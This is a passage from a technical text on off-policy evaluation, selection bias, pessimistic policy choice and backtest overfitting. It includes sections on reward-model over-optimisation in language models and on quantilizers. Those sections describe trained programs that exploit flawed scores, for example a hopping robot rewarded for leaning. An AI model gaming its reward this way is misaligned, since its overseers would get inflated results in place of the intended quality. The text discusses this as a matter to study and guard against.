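Cortez and colleagues use such measurements to predict the effect of a full release without knowing who affects whom. They assume that each outcome is a sum of effects from groups of at most β people. The expected average outcome is then a polynomial of degree β in the share treated, and β + 1 measurements determine it. Congestion on the side road comes from pairs of drivers, so β = 2 and the average trip is 20 − 10s + 30s² minutes. From the averages at shares of 0%, 10% and 20%, an evaluator can calculate the average at 100%:

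36 × 20 − 80 × 19.3 + 45 × 19.2 = 40

The average trip got shorter at each stage of this rollout, yet the calculation correctly predicts that a full release would double the average trip time. The large multipliers in the calculation magnify errors, so an error of 0.1 minutes in the average at the 10% stage changes the prediction by 8 minutes.

According to *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024), extrapolating from a rollout that stops at a share p multiplies the variance by about (β/p)^(2β). With p = 20%, this factor is 10,000 for β = 2 and about 11 million for β = 3. The paper's design reduces the factor by concentrating the rollout in one part of the population, where a larger share can receive the treatment. This adds bias if people there interact with people elsewhere.

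The evaluator also has to know β, and a small β generally rules out thresholds. Suppose the side road has a bridge that jams once 60% of drivers use it. A rollout that stopped at 20% would produce the same data whether or not the bridge could jam.

Some effects take longer to appear than the rollout lasts. When Heckman and colleagues simulated students who didn't foresee the fall in graduates' wages, early enrolment was much closer to the fixed-wage estimate. A government watching only the first few years might conclude that the estimate was right.

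Early users may also respond differently from later ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a company that tests a routing app in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users' behaviour confirms the app's predictions while everyone else's contradicts them. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error, assuming that the data change smoothly with the model. The limits depend on the number of test users and the share who changed their behaviour because of the predictions. In a case study using German employment records, the limit rose as the employment service assigned more people to job training based on its predictions.

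## Choosing among policies by their estimated values

An evaluator who picks the policy with the highest estimated value from many candidates should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased and deploying the policy changes nothing else. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Investors who pick a trading rule by its past returns face the same problem.

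Suppose 100 policies are all truly worth 0.70, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.03. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the policy with the highest estimate appears to be worth about 0.775. The usual 95% confidence interval for that policy misses its true value about 92% of the time.

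To prove the general result, write V̂ᵢ for the estimated value of policy i and Vᵢ for its true value. Let j be the policy with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

V̂ⱼ − Vⱼ ≥ V̂ⱼ − V_b ≥ V̂_b − V_b

The first inequality holds because no policy has a higher true value than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than j's. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. This proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

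When the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard errors for two options and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller if one option is clearly the best. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, it is 0.54 standard errors, compared with 0.85 for three equally good options. Smith and Winkler originally reported the 0.54 figure as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007.

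Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the disappointment. Off-policy estimates are often correlated because they come from the same log. If every pair of estimates in the example had a correlation of 0.75, the winner's estimated value would be about 0.738.

Selection can also happen inside a single policy. Suppose a hospital divides its patients into 50 groups and gives each group whichever of two treatments has the higher estimated success rate. If both treatments succeed 70% of the time in every group, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 5 points, the policy's estimated success rate will be about 72.8%, though its true rate is 70%. Adding more groups of this kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the 2.8-point overestimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this version of the problem in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post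 about his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu.

### Why poorly supported policies win

Gelman points out that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If all the estimates are equally precise and the evaluator knows nothing else about the policies, the policy with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But off-policy estimates differ greatly in precision, because a policy that departs further from the logged decisions has larger importance weights.

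Suppose 90 of the 100 policies resemble the logging policy. Each has a true value of 0.70, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The other ten differ more from the logging policy, and they have a true value of only 0.65 and estimates with a standard error of 0.10. The highest estimate among the 90 averages about 0.725. About 92% of the time, at least one of the ten worse policies gets a higher estimate than all 90 by chance. The highest of all 100 estimates averages about 0.81.

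Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem *spurious correlation*. The same random errors affect both which policy is chosen and its estimated value. In their simplest example, an action can be chosen because the log contains only one try of it, which happened to go well. The problem is worse for sequences of decisions, because a log is less likely to contain enough cases of every action in every state.

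### Fresh data for the winner

An evaluator can choose a policy using one part of the log and estimate its value using another. The errors in the second part did not affect the choice, so the estimate is unbiased again. In the first example, splitting the log in half raises each standard error from 0.03 to about 0.042. The winner's estimated value would be about 0.81 on the first half, but its estimate on the second half would average 0.70.

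Re-estimating the winner's value on the second half of the data corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the choice, which the evaluator made using only the first half. The correction also works only once. If the evaluator keeps using the first half to pick new policies until one does well on the second, the second half has become part of the selection.

New records can also have the same faults as the records used to choose a policy. Komorowski and colleagues chose the AI Clinician from 500 versions and then tested it on data from other hospitals. This guarded against choosing a version whose estimated value was high by chance, but not against hidden confounding or poor overlap. An on-policy test of the chosen policy avoids both problems.

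### Shrinking and penalising estimates

Other remedies change how policies are ranked. The table shows three of them applied to two typical leading policies from the second example. The familiar policy has an estimate of 0.725 with a standard error of 0.01, and the unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.81 with a standard error of 0.10.

| Ranking by | Familiar policy | Unfamiliar policy |
|---|---|---|
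| Estimate | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Posterior mean | 0.723 | 0.709 |
| Estimate minus one standard error | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| Lower bound valid for all 100 policies at once | 0.690 | 0.462 |

Smith and Winkler recommend the second row. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the estimates, and then combines it with each estimate. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has standard error s, the result is the *posterior mean*:

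m + (V̂ − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The table uses m = 0.70 and τ = 0.03. The familiar policy keeps 90% of its apparent advantage over the prior mean, and the unfamiliar one keeps only 8%. If the prior is right, a policy's posterior mean equals its expected value given all the data. This holds for whichever policy the evaluator chooses from the data, so on average the chosen policy's value does not fall short of its posterior mean.

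Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior should come from. One answer is a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the prior from the estimated values of all the policies. In the first example, the 100 estimates would vary about as much as sampling error alone predicts, so the model would estimate that the policies' values hardly differ and move the winner's estimate back to about 0.70. But this assumes the policies are comparable, and a prior learned from 90 variations on ordinary practice may be a poor guide to a strategy unlike any of them.

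Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the policy whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors before its true value fell below that minimum. With a minimum of 0.69, the familiar policy's estimate could be 3.5 standard errors too high and the unfamiliar policy's 1.2, so the evaluator chooses the familiar one. With a minimum of 0.75, the familiar policy's estimate is already below the minimum, so the evaluator chooses the unfamiliar one. An evaluator whose minimum exceeds the estimated values of the well-supported policies will therefore still choose the one with less support.

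Swaminathan and Joachims penalise uncertainty directly in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. In terms of value, their method chooses the policy with the highest

V̂(π) − λ √(variance of the weighted outcomes / n)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third row of the table uses λ = 1. They trained classifiers on artificial logs made from four datasets, using two optimisation methods. Adding the penalty reduced the number of wrong labels in all eight comparisons, by between 0.3% and 25%. When the logging policy hardly varied its choices, the new classifier did no better than always taking the logging policy's most likely choice.

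A variance penalty doesn't guard against missing overlap, because a policy that avoids every logged action has an importance-sampling estimate of 0 with zero variance. If outcomes range from −1 to 0, with 0 the best, that policy gets the highest possible score. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale outcomes so that missing outcomes count as the worst possible result.

### The guarantee for pessimism

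*Pessimism* means ranking policies by a lower bound on their value. Let R(π) be an error limit for each policy, and suppose that the true value of every policy under consideration lies within R(π) of its estimate. The evaluator chooses the policy π̂ with the highest V̂(π) − R(π). For any other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − R(π) ≥ V(π) − 2R(π)

The first and last steps use the error limits, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The chosen policy can therefore be worse than π by at most 2R(π), which depends only on how precisely π can be evaluated from the log. Errors in the estimates of other policies don't affect this bound as long as they stay within their limits.

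In the table's last row, R is 3.48 standard errors, which is wide enough for all 100 limits to hold at once with at least 95% probability. The chosen policy is then at most 7 percentage points worse than any of the familiar policies. It could be up to 70 points worse than an unfamiliar policy, so the guarantee is nearly useless for that comparison. Picking the highest estimate gives a much weaker guarantee against the familiar policies, because an unfamiliar policy might have the highest estimate by luck and could be up to 38 points worse than a familiar one.

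*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) constructs such limits for large collections of policies when the propensities are known. If the best policy's actions all have propensities of at least C, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Cn), apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees depended on the lowest propensity of any action, including actions that no good policy would take. The limits must be wider for a more flexible collection of policies, because one of its policies is more likely to look good by luck.

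For sequences of decisions, Jin, Yang and Wang apply the penalty at every step. Their *pessimistic value iteration* works backwards like fitted Q-evaluation, but it builds a new policy instead of evaluating a given one:

1. At each step, fit a prediction of the reward plus the predicted total from the next state onwards.
2. Subtract Γₜ(s, a), a limit on the error of that prediction for state s and action a.
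3. In each state, choose the action with the highest reduced prediction, and use that prediction at the previous step.

If the limits hold, the reduced predictions never overstate the value of the policy they produce. For a comparison policy π, each step understates the reward plus the predicted later total by at most 2Γₜ. Adding these amounts along the path that π would follow gives

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₜ E_π[Γₜ(sₜ, aₜ)]

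The average is over the states and actions that π would produce, so the log needs to cover only those. For example, if the limit is 0.05 stable mornings for each decision the comparison policy makes in the 13-day hospital stay, the learned policy can lose at most 1.3 mornings.

When there are few enough states and actions to count, Γ can be a constant divided by √(N + 1), where N is how many times the log records that action in that state at that step. Jin, Yang and Wang proved that, for problems with a suitable linear structure, no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee. The remaining gap depends on the number of features and the horizon.

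The theorem assumes that the log correctly represents what each action does in each state. If there is hidden confounding, the error limits could be narrow but wrong, and choosing pessimistically would favour a policy whose estimate was precise but biased.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

Developers often fit a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a response, and then train a language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. The reward model is an outcome model, and training searches an enormous number of policies for one with a high predicted rating. *Reward over-optimisation* occurs when the predicted rating keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

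This can happen without any further training in best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of a model's responses correctly but gives the highest scores to the other 1%, which are worthless. Best-of-N then returns a worthless response whenever the N responses include one. The chance of this is 10% for N = 10, 63% for N = 100 and over 99% for N = 500.

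If a reward model overrates 1% of the original model's responses by a full point on a scale from 0 to 1 and scores the rest correctly, its root mean squared error on that model's responses is only 0.1. The standard accuracy test uses the original model's responses, so the reward model looks accurate until a search guided by its scores starts to favour the responses it overrates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate this risk to coverage, which they define for a comparison policy π* and the original model π_ref as

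C = E_π*[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where x is the prompt and y the response. This is the average importance weight under π*, and the effective sample size is roughly the size of the log divided by C. For "always B" in the hospital, C is 3.125, which gives the earlier figure of 320 out of 1,000.

Any method of selecting responses provably falls short of the comparison policy in some cases by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's responses. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this shortfall is at least 0.25. More computation can't remove it, because the original model rarely produces the responses that matter and the reward model may be wrong about them.

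Best-of-N can come close to this limit if the original model covers good responses especially well and the developer picks the right N, but it can get worse if N is too large. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a pessimistic alternative, which accepts or rejects sampled responses so that the result doesn't depart too far from the original model, and proved that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative avoided the decline. The developer still has to choose how strongly to limit departures.

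### Penalties for departing from a reference model

During training, developers commonly subtract a *divergence penalty*, which measures how far the new model has moved from a reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the importance weight under the new policy. If r̂ is the reward model's score and β the strength of the penalty, the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence is

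π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y) / β)

A response that the reference model would never give still has probability zero under the new model, but the penalty may not prevent over-optimisation of a rare response. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are worthless but score 1, and all the others score 0.5. The new model gives worthless responses 2.7% of the time with β = 0.5 and 60% of the time with β = 0.1.

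Huang and colleagues instead use the *chi-squared divergence*, which equals the average importance weight minus 1. If a model gave only responses from the rare 1%, in their original proportions, the KL divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6, while the chi-squared divergence would be 99. Chi-squared penalties therefore discourage large weights much more strongly than KL penalties do. This suits the lower bound, which also depends on the average weight.

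Both penalties use distance from the reference model as a proxy for the reward model's error, so they also penalise a new response that the reward model scores correctly.

### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes a different limit on optimisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working there. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions of a base policy, such as human behaviour, by their estimated value, then samples from the top share q in proportion to how often the base policy takes them. With human behaviour as the base policy and q = 0.1, it samples from the top 10% of what people would do.

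In the discrete case, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that a quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base policy D does. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a) c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a. Suppose human staff cause a certain kind of harm in one decision in 10,000, and the estimated values ignore it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes that harm in at most one decision in 1,000, even if the estimates rank every harmful action at the top. A program that always takes the highest-rated action could cause it every time.

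Pessimism requires valid bounds on the estimation errors, while a quantilizer requires only a base policy whose expected cost is tolerable. Taylor proved that if nothing more is known about the hidden costs, no other method has a better worst-case guarantee. Best-of-N sampling has a similar property, since it makes any response at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy.

The guarantee weakens when a program makes many decisions. A program that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately, with q = 0.1, could make a harmful plan ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the program needs examples of whole human plans to choose from.

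Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the estimates mainly leaving out costs. If they leave out benefits of unlimited size but only limited costs, either imitating people or choosing the policy with the highest estimate has the best guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a program had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but its score depended on how far the robot leaned. In all three tasks, programs trained to maximise the flawed score learned to exploit it, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The programs had only samples of human play and learned to copy them imperfectly, so the theoretical guarantee didn't strictly apply.

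### The price of caution

The lower bound on a policy's value can be low because the policy is bad or because nobody has tried it. The logs would be the same whether an untried treatment cured every mild patient or none, so a pessimistic rule would make the same choice in both cases. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, based on human play, would make AlphaGo's move 37 at most once in 1,000 opportunities.

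The method of Jin, Ren and colleagues is especially strict. It sets a policy's estimate to minus infinity if the policy would take an action with zero propensity in even one logged case. A policy that tries something new on one patient in 1,000 therefore ranks below every policy with full overlap. Assuming the worst outcome for that patient would lower the policy's estimated value by at most 0.001, so an evaluator who can bound the possible harm doesn't need such a strict rule.

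Despite this drawback, pessimism is easiest to justify when a program searches many untried strategies, because a high estimate may mostly reflect error, and a larger search finds larger errors. Pessimism also limits how much worse the chosen policy can be than any policy well supported by the data, so an organisation whose existing practice is good gives up only improvements it could not have reliably identified.

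If existing practice is bad, a policy that does nearly as well as the best policy supported by the data may still be bad. Caution can also perpetuate itself, because a program that avoids untried actions produces new logs that still contain no outcomes for them. Programs that learn by experimenting often add a bonus for uncertainty instead. Jin, Yang and Wang note that their penalty is that bonus with its sign reversed.

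A strategy that should not be deployed may still be worth testing. Suppose a hospital system will treat 100,000 patients, 70% of them successfully under its present policy. A new strategy has a 5% chance of raising the success rate to 80% and a 95% chance of lowering it to 60%. Deploying it for everyone would reduce expected successes by 9,000, so a pessimistic rule is right to reject it. Trying it on 1,000 patients first would reduce expected successes among them by only 90, and would almost certainly show whether the strategy is better. If it is, using it for the remaining patients would add 9,900 successes. A 5% chance of that gain adds 495 expected successes, so the trial has an expected net benefit of 405.

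This calculation assumes that the trial can harm only the 1,000 patients in it. If one bad decision could cause severe and irreversible harm to people outside the trial, even a small chance of that harm could outweigh the 405 successes, and we can't estimate that chance from the log.

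## Backtesting trading strategies

Finance has tested new strategies on historical data for longer than any other field. A *backtest* simulates what an investor would have earned by following a strategy over some past period.

Prices show what a trade would have earned even if nobody made it, so lack of overlap, a serious obstacle in hospitals and courts, is not a problem in backtesting. If a share rose from $50 to $52 in a week, an extra 100 shares bought at the start would have earned $200 before costs. An analyst can therefore evaluate a strategy that no investor has tried, without propensities or importance weights. Hidden confounding doesn't matter either, because anyone who bought the share would have earned the same return, whatever the actual buyers knew.

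Backtesting on historical prices works only for trades too small to move the price. Suppose a strategy earns 0.3% per trade at historical prices, but every $1 million in an order raises the price of the whole order by 0.05%. A $3 million trade then earns $4,500, half of what the backtest predicts, and a $6 million trade earns nothing.

Small traders still face two problems. Markets change, and people usually try many strategies before choosing one, so the winner's past returns are partly luck. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) traces economists' work on the second problem back to a 1990 paper by Lo and MacKinlay. White's Reality Check (2000) uses resampled data to test whether the best of the strategies tried is better than chance would explain. Mistakes in the simulation are a separate risk. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that a strategy can pass every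 such statistical test and still give materially different results in different backtesting programs.

### How long a backtest needs to be

Investors usually compare strategies by their *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. With q returns per year, the annual figure is

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

A strategy that beats the safe asset by 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

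For a strategy with no skill, the estimated annual ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y after y years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use this to calculate how good the best of N worthless strategies will look. If the strategies are independent and their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, the highest estimate averages about

(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

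Here Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 45 strategies the bracketed term is 2.24, so in a five-year backtest the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.24/√5 = 1.0. With two years of data, the best of only seven strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.0.

Solving the formula for y gives the *minimum backtest length*. An investor who would be impressed by a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs more than five years of data if the researcher tried 45 strategies. A backtest longer than the minimum can still mislead, because the formula describes only the average result of luck. Using the number of strategies tried as N overstates the problem when the strategies are variations on one rule, because their results are correlated.

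None of this is possible unless the researcher reports N. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding failed trials to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 102,400 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that prices will fall. Each month he drops the people who received the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten months, 100 people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

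### The probability of backtest overfitting

In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and tried 8,800 combinations of settings to find the best days of the month to hold the asset. The best combination entered on the 11th business day of each month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the other 8,799 attempts would put the chance of getting such a result without skill below 1%.

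Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that the usual safeguard, testing the best-performing strategy on held-back data, is unreliable for backtests. If the held-back data is public, researchers may already have used it, and even if they haven't, they know roughly what markets did in those years. Holding back the latest data also means choosing the strategy without the period most like the future.

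Their alternative, *combinatorially symmetric cross-validation*, uses every part of the history for both choosing and testing:

1. Put the returns of all N strategies in a table, with one row per day and one column per strategy.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length, such as 16.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the chosen blocks.
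5. Rank all the strategies by their Sharpe ratios in the remaining blocks, and note whether the winner from step 4 is below the median.
6. Calculate the share of choices in which it is. This share is the *probability of backtest overfitting*.

A probability of overfitting near 50% means that picking the backtest's winner is about as good as picking a strategy at random. The probability was 55% for the random prices. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect by raising returns on five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

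The method compares strategies with each other, so if all of them are equally good, the estimated probability of overfitting is high even though any choice would be fine. It can't detect unrealistic trading costs in a backtest or a change in the market after the data end. Leaving failed strategies out of the table makes the result too optimistic. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest probability of overfitting, because that search would overfit the test itself.

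They also make the stronger claim that a good backtest from an uncontrolled search predicts *losses*. If two strategies have the same average return and volatility over the whole period, the one that did better in the first half must have done worse in the second. Returns that drift back towards a long-run level have a similar effect. But when they simulated returns with neither property, the strategy with the best backtest had a later Sharpe ratio of zero on average, not a negative one. Live results are needed to show whether real strategies reverse.

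### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a single reported Sharpe ratio for both the number of trials and returns that don't follow a bell curve. For T returns, with the Sharpe ratio measured per period instead of per year,

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR² / 4) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and SR₀ is the expected highest Sharpe ratio among N strategies without skill. The skewness γ₃ is negative for a strategy that makes many small gains and a few large losses, and the kurtosis γ₄ is high if extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which lowers the score of a strategy whose Sharpe ratio exceeds SR₀. The result is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of SR₀ would have done worse than the one observed.

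In the random-price example, the annual Sharpe ratio estimated from four years of data has a standard error of 0.5. Many of the 8,800 settings overlap, since entering a day later changes only part of each holding period. If the settings amount to 100 independent trials, SR₀ is 2.53 × 0.5 = 1.27. This equals the winner's Sharpe ratio, so the deflated ratio is 50%. If all 8,800 were independent, SR₀ would be 1.9 and the deflated ratio about 10%. With no correction for the number of trials, it would be over 99%.

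A short test after a long search can be impossible for any realistic strategy to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) records 545 trials and 139 days of test data. The threshold for one of its strategies is a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year, which is far above what any of the strategies achieved. Failing such a test is weak evidence that a strategy has no skill.

Harvey and Liu argue in *Backtesting* that the reduction applied to a backtested Sharpe ratio should depend on how strong the result is, whereas many investors just halve it. A *t-ratio* is an estimate divided by its standard error. For a strategy's average return, it is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. If a researcher runs ten trials and corrects for them by multiplying the p-value by ten, a t-ratio of 2 shrinks by 63%, to 0.75, while a t-ratio of 5 shrinks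 by only 9%, so halving both Sharpe ratios would cut the first too little and the second too much.

### Backtests compared with live results

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared backtests with live results for 215 strategies that 15 investment banks offered to clients. The strategies followed fixed rules, such as buying shares that looked cheap. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, a fall of about 73%. Only 18 strategies did as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. The positive median suggests that an impressive backtest more often leads to a small gain than to a loss.

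The fall was about 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which is consistent with overfitting, because more rules and settings allow more trials. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports a median fall of 62% when only the three years before launch are compared with the three years after. This shorter comparison must still include the crash of 2008 and 2009 for many of the strategies, because 96 of them went live between 2005 and 2009, although the article treats the comparison as a way to exclude the crash. Changing markets may therefore explain part of the fall.

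The Sharpe ratios of strategies that banks had withdrawn fell even further, by 90%, according to the trade-press article *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*. A study that includes only surviving strategies therefore understates how much backtests exaggerate performance.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, an online platform for developing and backtesting strategies. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and the gap between backtest and later results was larger for algorithms that users had backtested more. Some of the later records covered only about six months. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of skill would have left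 much of the variation unexplained.

### Do published findings hold up?

Academic papers provide another test, because their publication dates separate the original data from later data. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 variables that researchers had found to predict which shares would do well. Compared with their returns in the original sample period, portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less outside that period and 58% less after publication.

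McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall as an upper limit on the effect of searching through data, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. The second part is a performative effect, so no correction for the number of trials could have predicted it. Returns remained higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where competitors should find it hardest to remove a profit.

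Researchers had long accepted a t-ratio above 2.0 as evidence that a variable predicts returns. One of the first such tests, in 1973, reported 2.57. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) accounted for the many variables researchers had since tried. They concluded that a new one needs a t-ratio above 3.0 and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. For a strategy with 20 years of data, the higher threshold raises the required Sharpe ratio from 0.45 to 0.67.

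Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, disagree. They estimate that correcting for selective publication reduces the returns of 156 published predictors by only 12%. The published returns vary far more than they would if the predictors were all noise that had happened to pass the usual threshold, since most such results would lie just above it. They calculate that a t-ratio of 1.8 is sufficient for predictors good enough to survive journal review.

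Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false finding. A variable with a t-ratio of 2.5 fails the stricter test but may still be real, so the share of findings that fail is larger than the share that are false. On one reading, the figures from Harvey and colleagues imply that at most 35% are false. The 12% correction is also compatible with McLean and Pontiff's upper limit of 26%. These results suggest that most published predictors contained some real information, and that much of their later decline came from competition rather than luck in the original data.

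### Models that remember the test period

*Look-ahead bias* occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the time of the trade. Ordinary cases are easy to fix, for example by using company accounts only from their release date onward. A language model is harder to test because its training data may include news from the whole test period. For example, a model trained on text up to 2025 can't trade as if it were 2022, because that text covers later events.

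It doesn't need to remember much. Suppose a model bets each day on whether a stock index will rise or fall. On nine days out of ten it guesses at random, and on the tenth it remembers the answer. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the typical move is 0.80 standard deviations, and the expected annual Sharpe ratio is

0.1 × 0.80 × √252 = 1.27

The random-price strategy had the same Sharpe ratio, but here the statistical corrections would not help. The model's advantage is real throughout the history, so it would do well in both halves of the cross-validation, and a longer backtest would raise its deflated Sharpe ratio. Holding back some of the history doesn't help either if the model's training data also covers that part. Testers can remove names and dates from the model's inputs, but it may still recognise a famous crash from the price pattern.

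The safest test uses only data from after the model's training ended, which takes time to accumulate. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of returns before the expected result is two standard errors above zero. If developers replace the model with one trained on those four years, they have to wait for new data again.

Language models can also propose and refine strategies much faster than people, which increases N. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) addresses both leakage and search in a system where language models develop trading strategies. A *trial ledger* records every distinct strategy the search evaluates, including each refinement, and the deflated Sharpe ratio uses this count instead of the researcher's own estimate. For their cross-validation, Bailey and colleagues instead recommend including only the final result of each guided search, because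 the method should compare strategies someone might really choose, and adding obviously poor ones would make the winner look better. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) considers how an autonomous search can exploit the deflation when the deflation is part of the search.

### Applying this to other AI policies

Developers in other fields can keep the same kind of record. It should include every prompt, training run, reward definition and intermediate version they compared, including those they discarded early. The AI Clinician's developers chose from 500 versions. If 500 versions were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best estimate would be about three standard errors too high.

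Data held back from the developers may still be in a model's training set, so an evaluator has to check both what the developers saw and what the model was trained on. Private hospital records are less likely to be in the training set than published cases. The cleanest approach is to fix the policy first and collect the test data afterwards. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting an investment strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results six months later.

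Evaluators should also expect a policy's performance to decline, but they can't assume it will fall by the 73% seen in bank strategies. Competitors erode a profitable pattern by trading on it, whereas a medical treatment doesn't become less effective when other hospitals learn about it. To estimate the decline for its own policies, an organisation would have to compare its past estimates with results after deployment, including for policies it later withdrew.

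## Judging superhuman AI by the outcomes of its decisions

Investors can judge a trading strategy by its returns without understanding why it works. The same approach is appealing for an AI whose reasoning nobody can assess, since people could still ask whether its decisions lead to good results. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of assessing an AI's reasoning with the example of a mediocre mathematician who has to oversee an AI that offers a novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

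To judge the AI by its outcomes before it makes any decisions, people would have to estimate those outcomes from records of human decisions. This is called off-policy evaluation. Its terms have the following meanings for an AI that advises governments on economic policy.

| Term | Meaning for an economic adviser |
|---|---|
| Logging policy | How past governments and central banks made decisions |
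| Target policy | How the AI would make them |
| Context | The statistics available at the time |
| Action | A package of taxes, spending and interest rates |
| Outcome | Measured results, such as income and employment five years later |
| Value | The average measured result if the AI made every decision |

The table contains nothing about the AI's reasoning, so a government could in principle use it to evaluate an adviser far more capable than its own economists. But economic policy violates nearly every assumption the estimate depends on.

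### Records of economic policy

A log of 40 countries over 50 years contains 2,000 yearly decisions. Suppose the AI recommends a package of five measures, and governments took each one in 10% of comparable years, independently of the others. The expected number of examples of the whole package in the log is then about 0.02. The log has no examples of a measure that no government has tried, so if an AI makes better decisions than people because it finds new measures, those decisions will lack overlap with the log.

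Hidden confounding is also likely. Governments often cut taxes because they have read confidential forecasts of a recession. If a tax cut adds 1 percentage point to growth, but governments cut taxes when growth would otherwise have been 3 points lower than in other years, logged growth will be 2 points lower after tax cuts than in other years.

Countries also affect each other, since one country's tax cut can draw investment away from its neighbours. A recession that hits all 40 countries at once gives an evaluator closer to one observation than 40. Businesses would also change their plans once they expected the AI's policies, especially if copies of the same program advised many governments.

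### Harms that the results leave out

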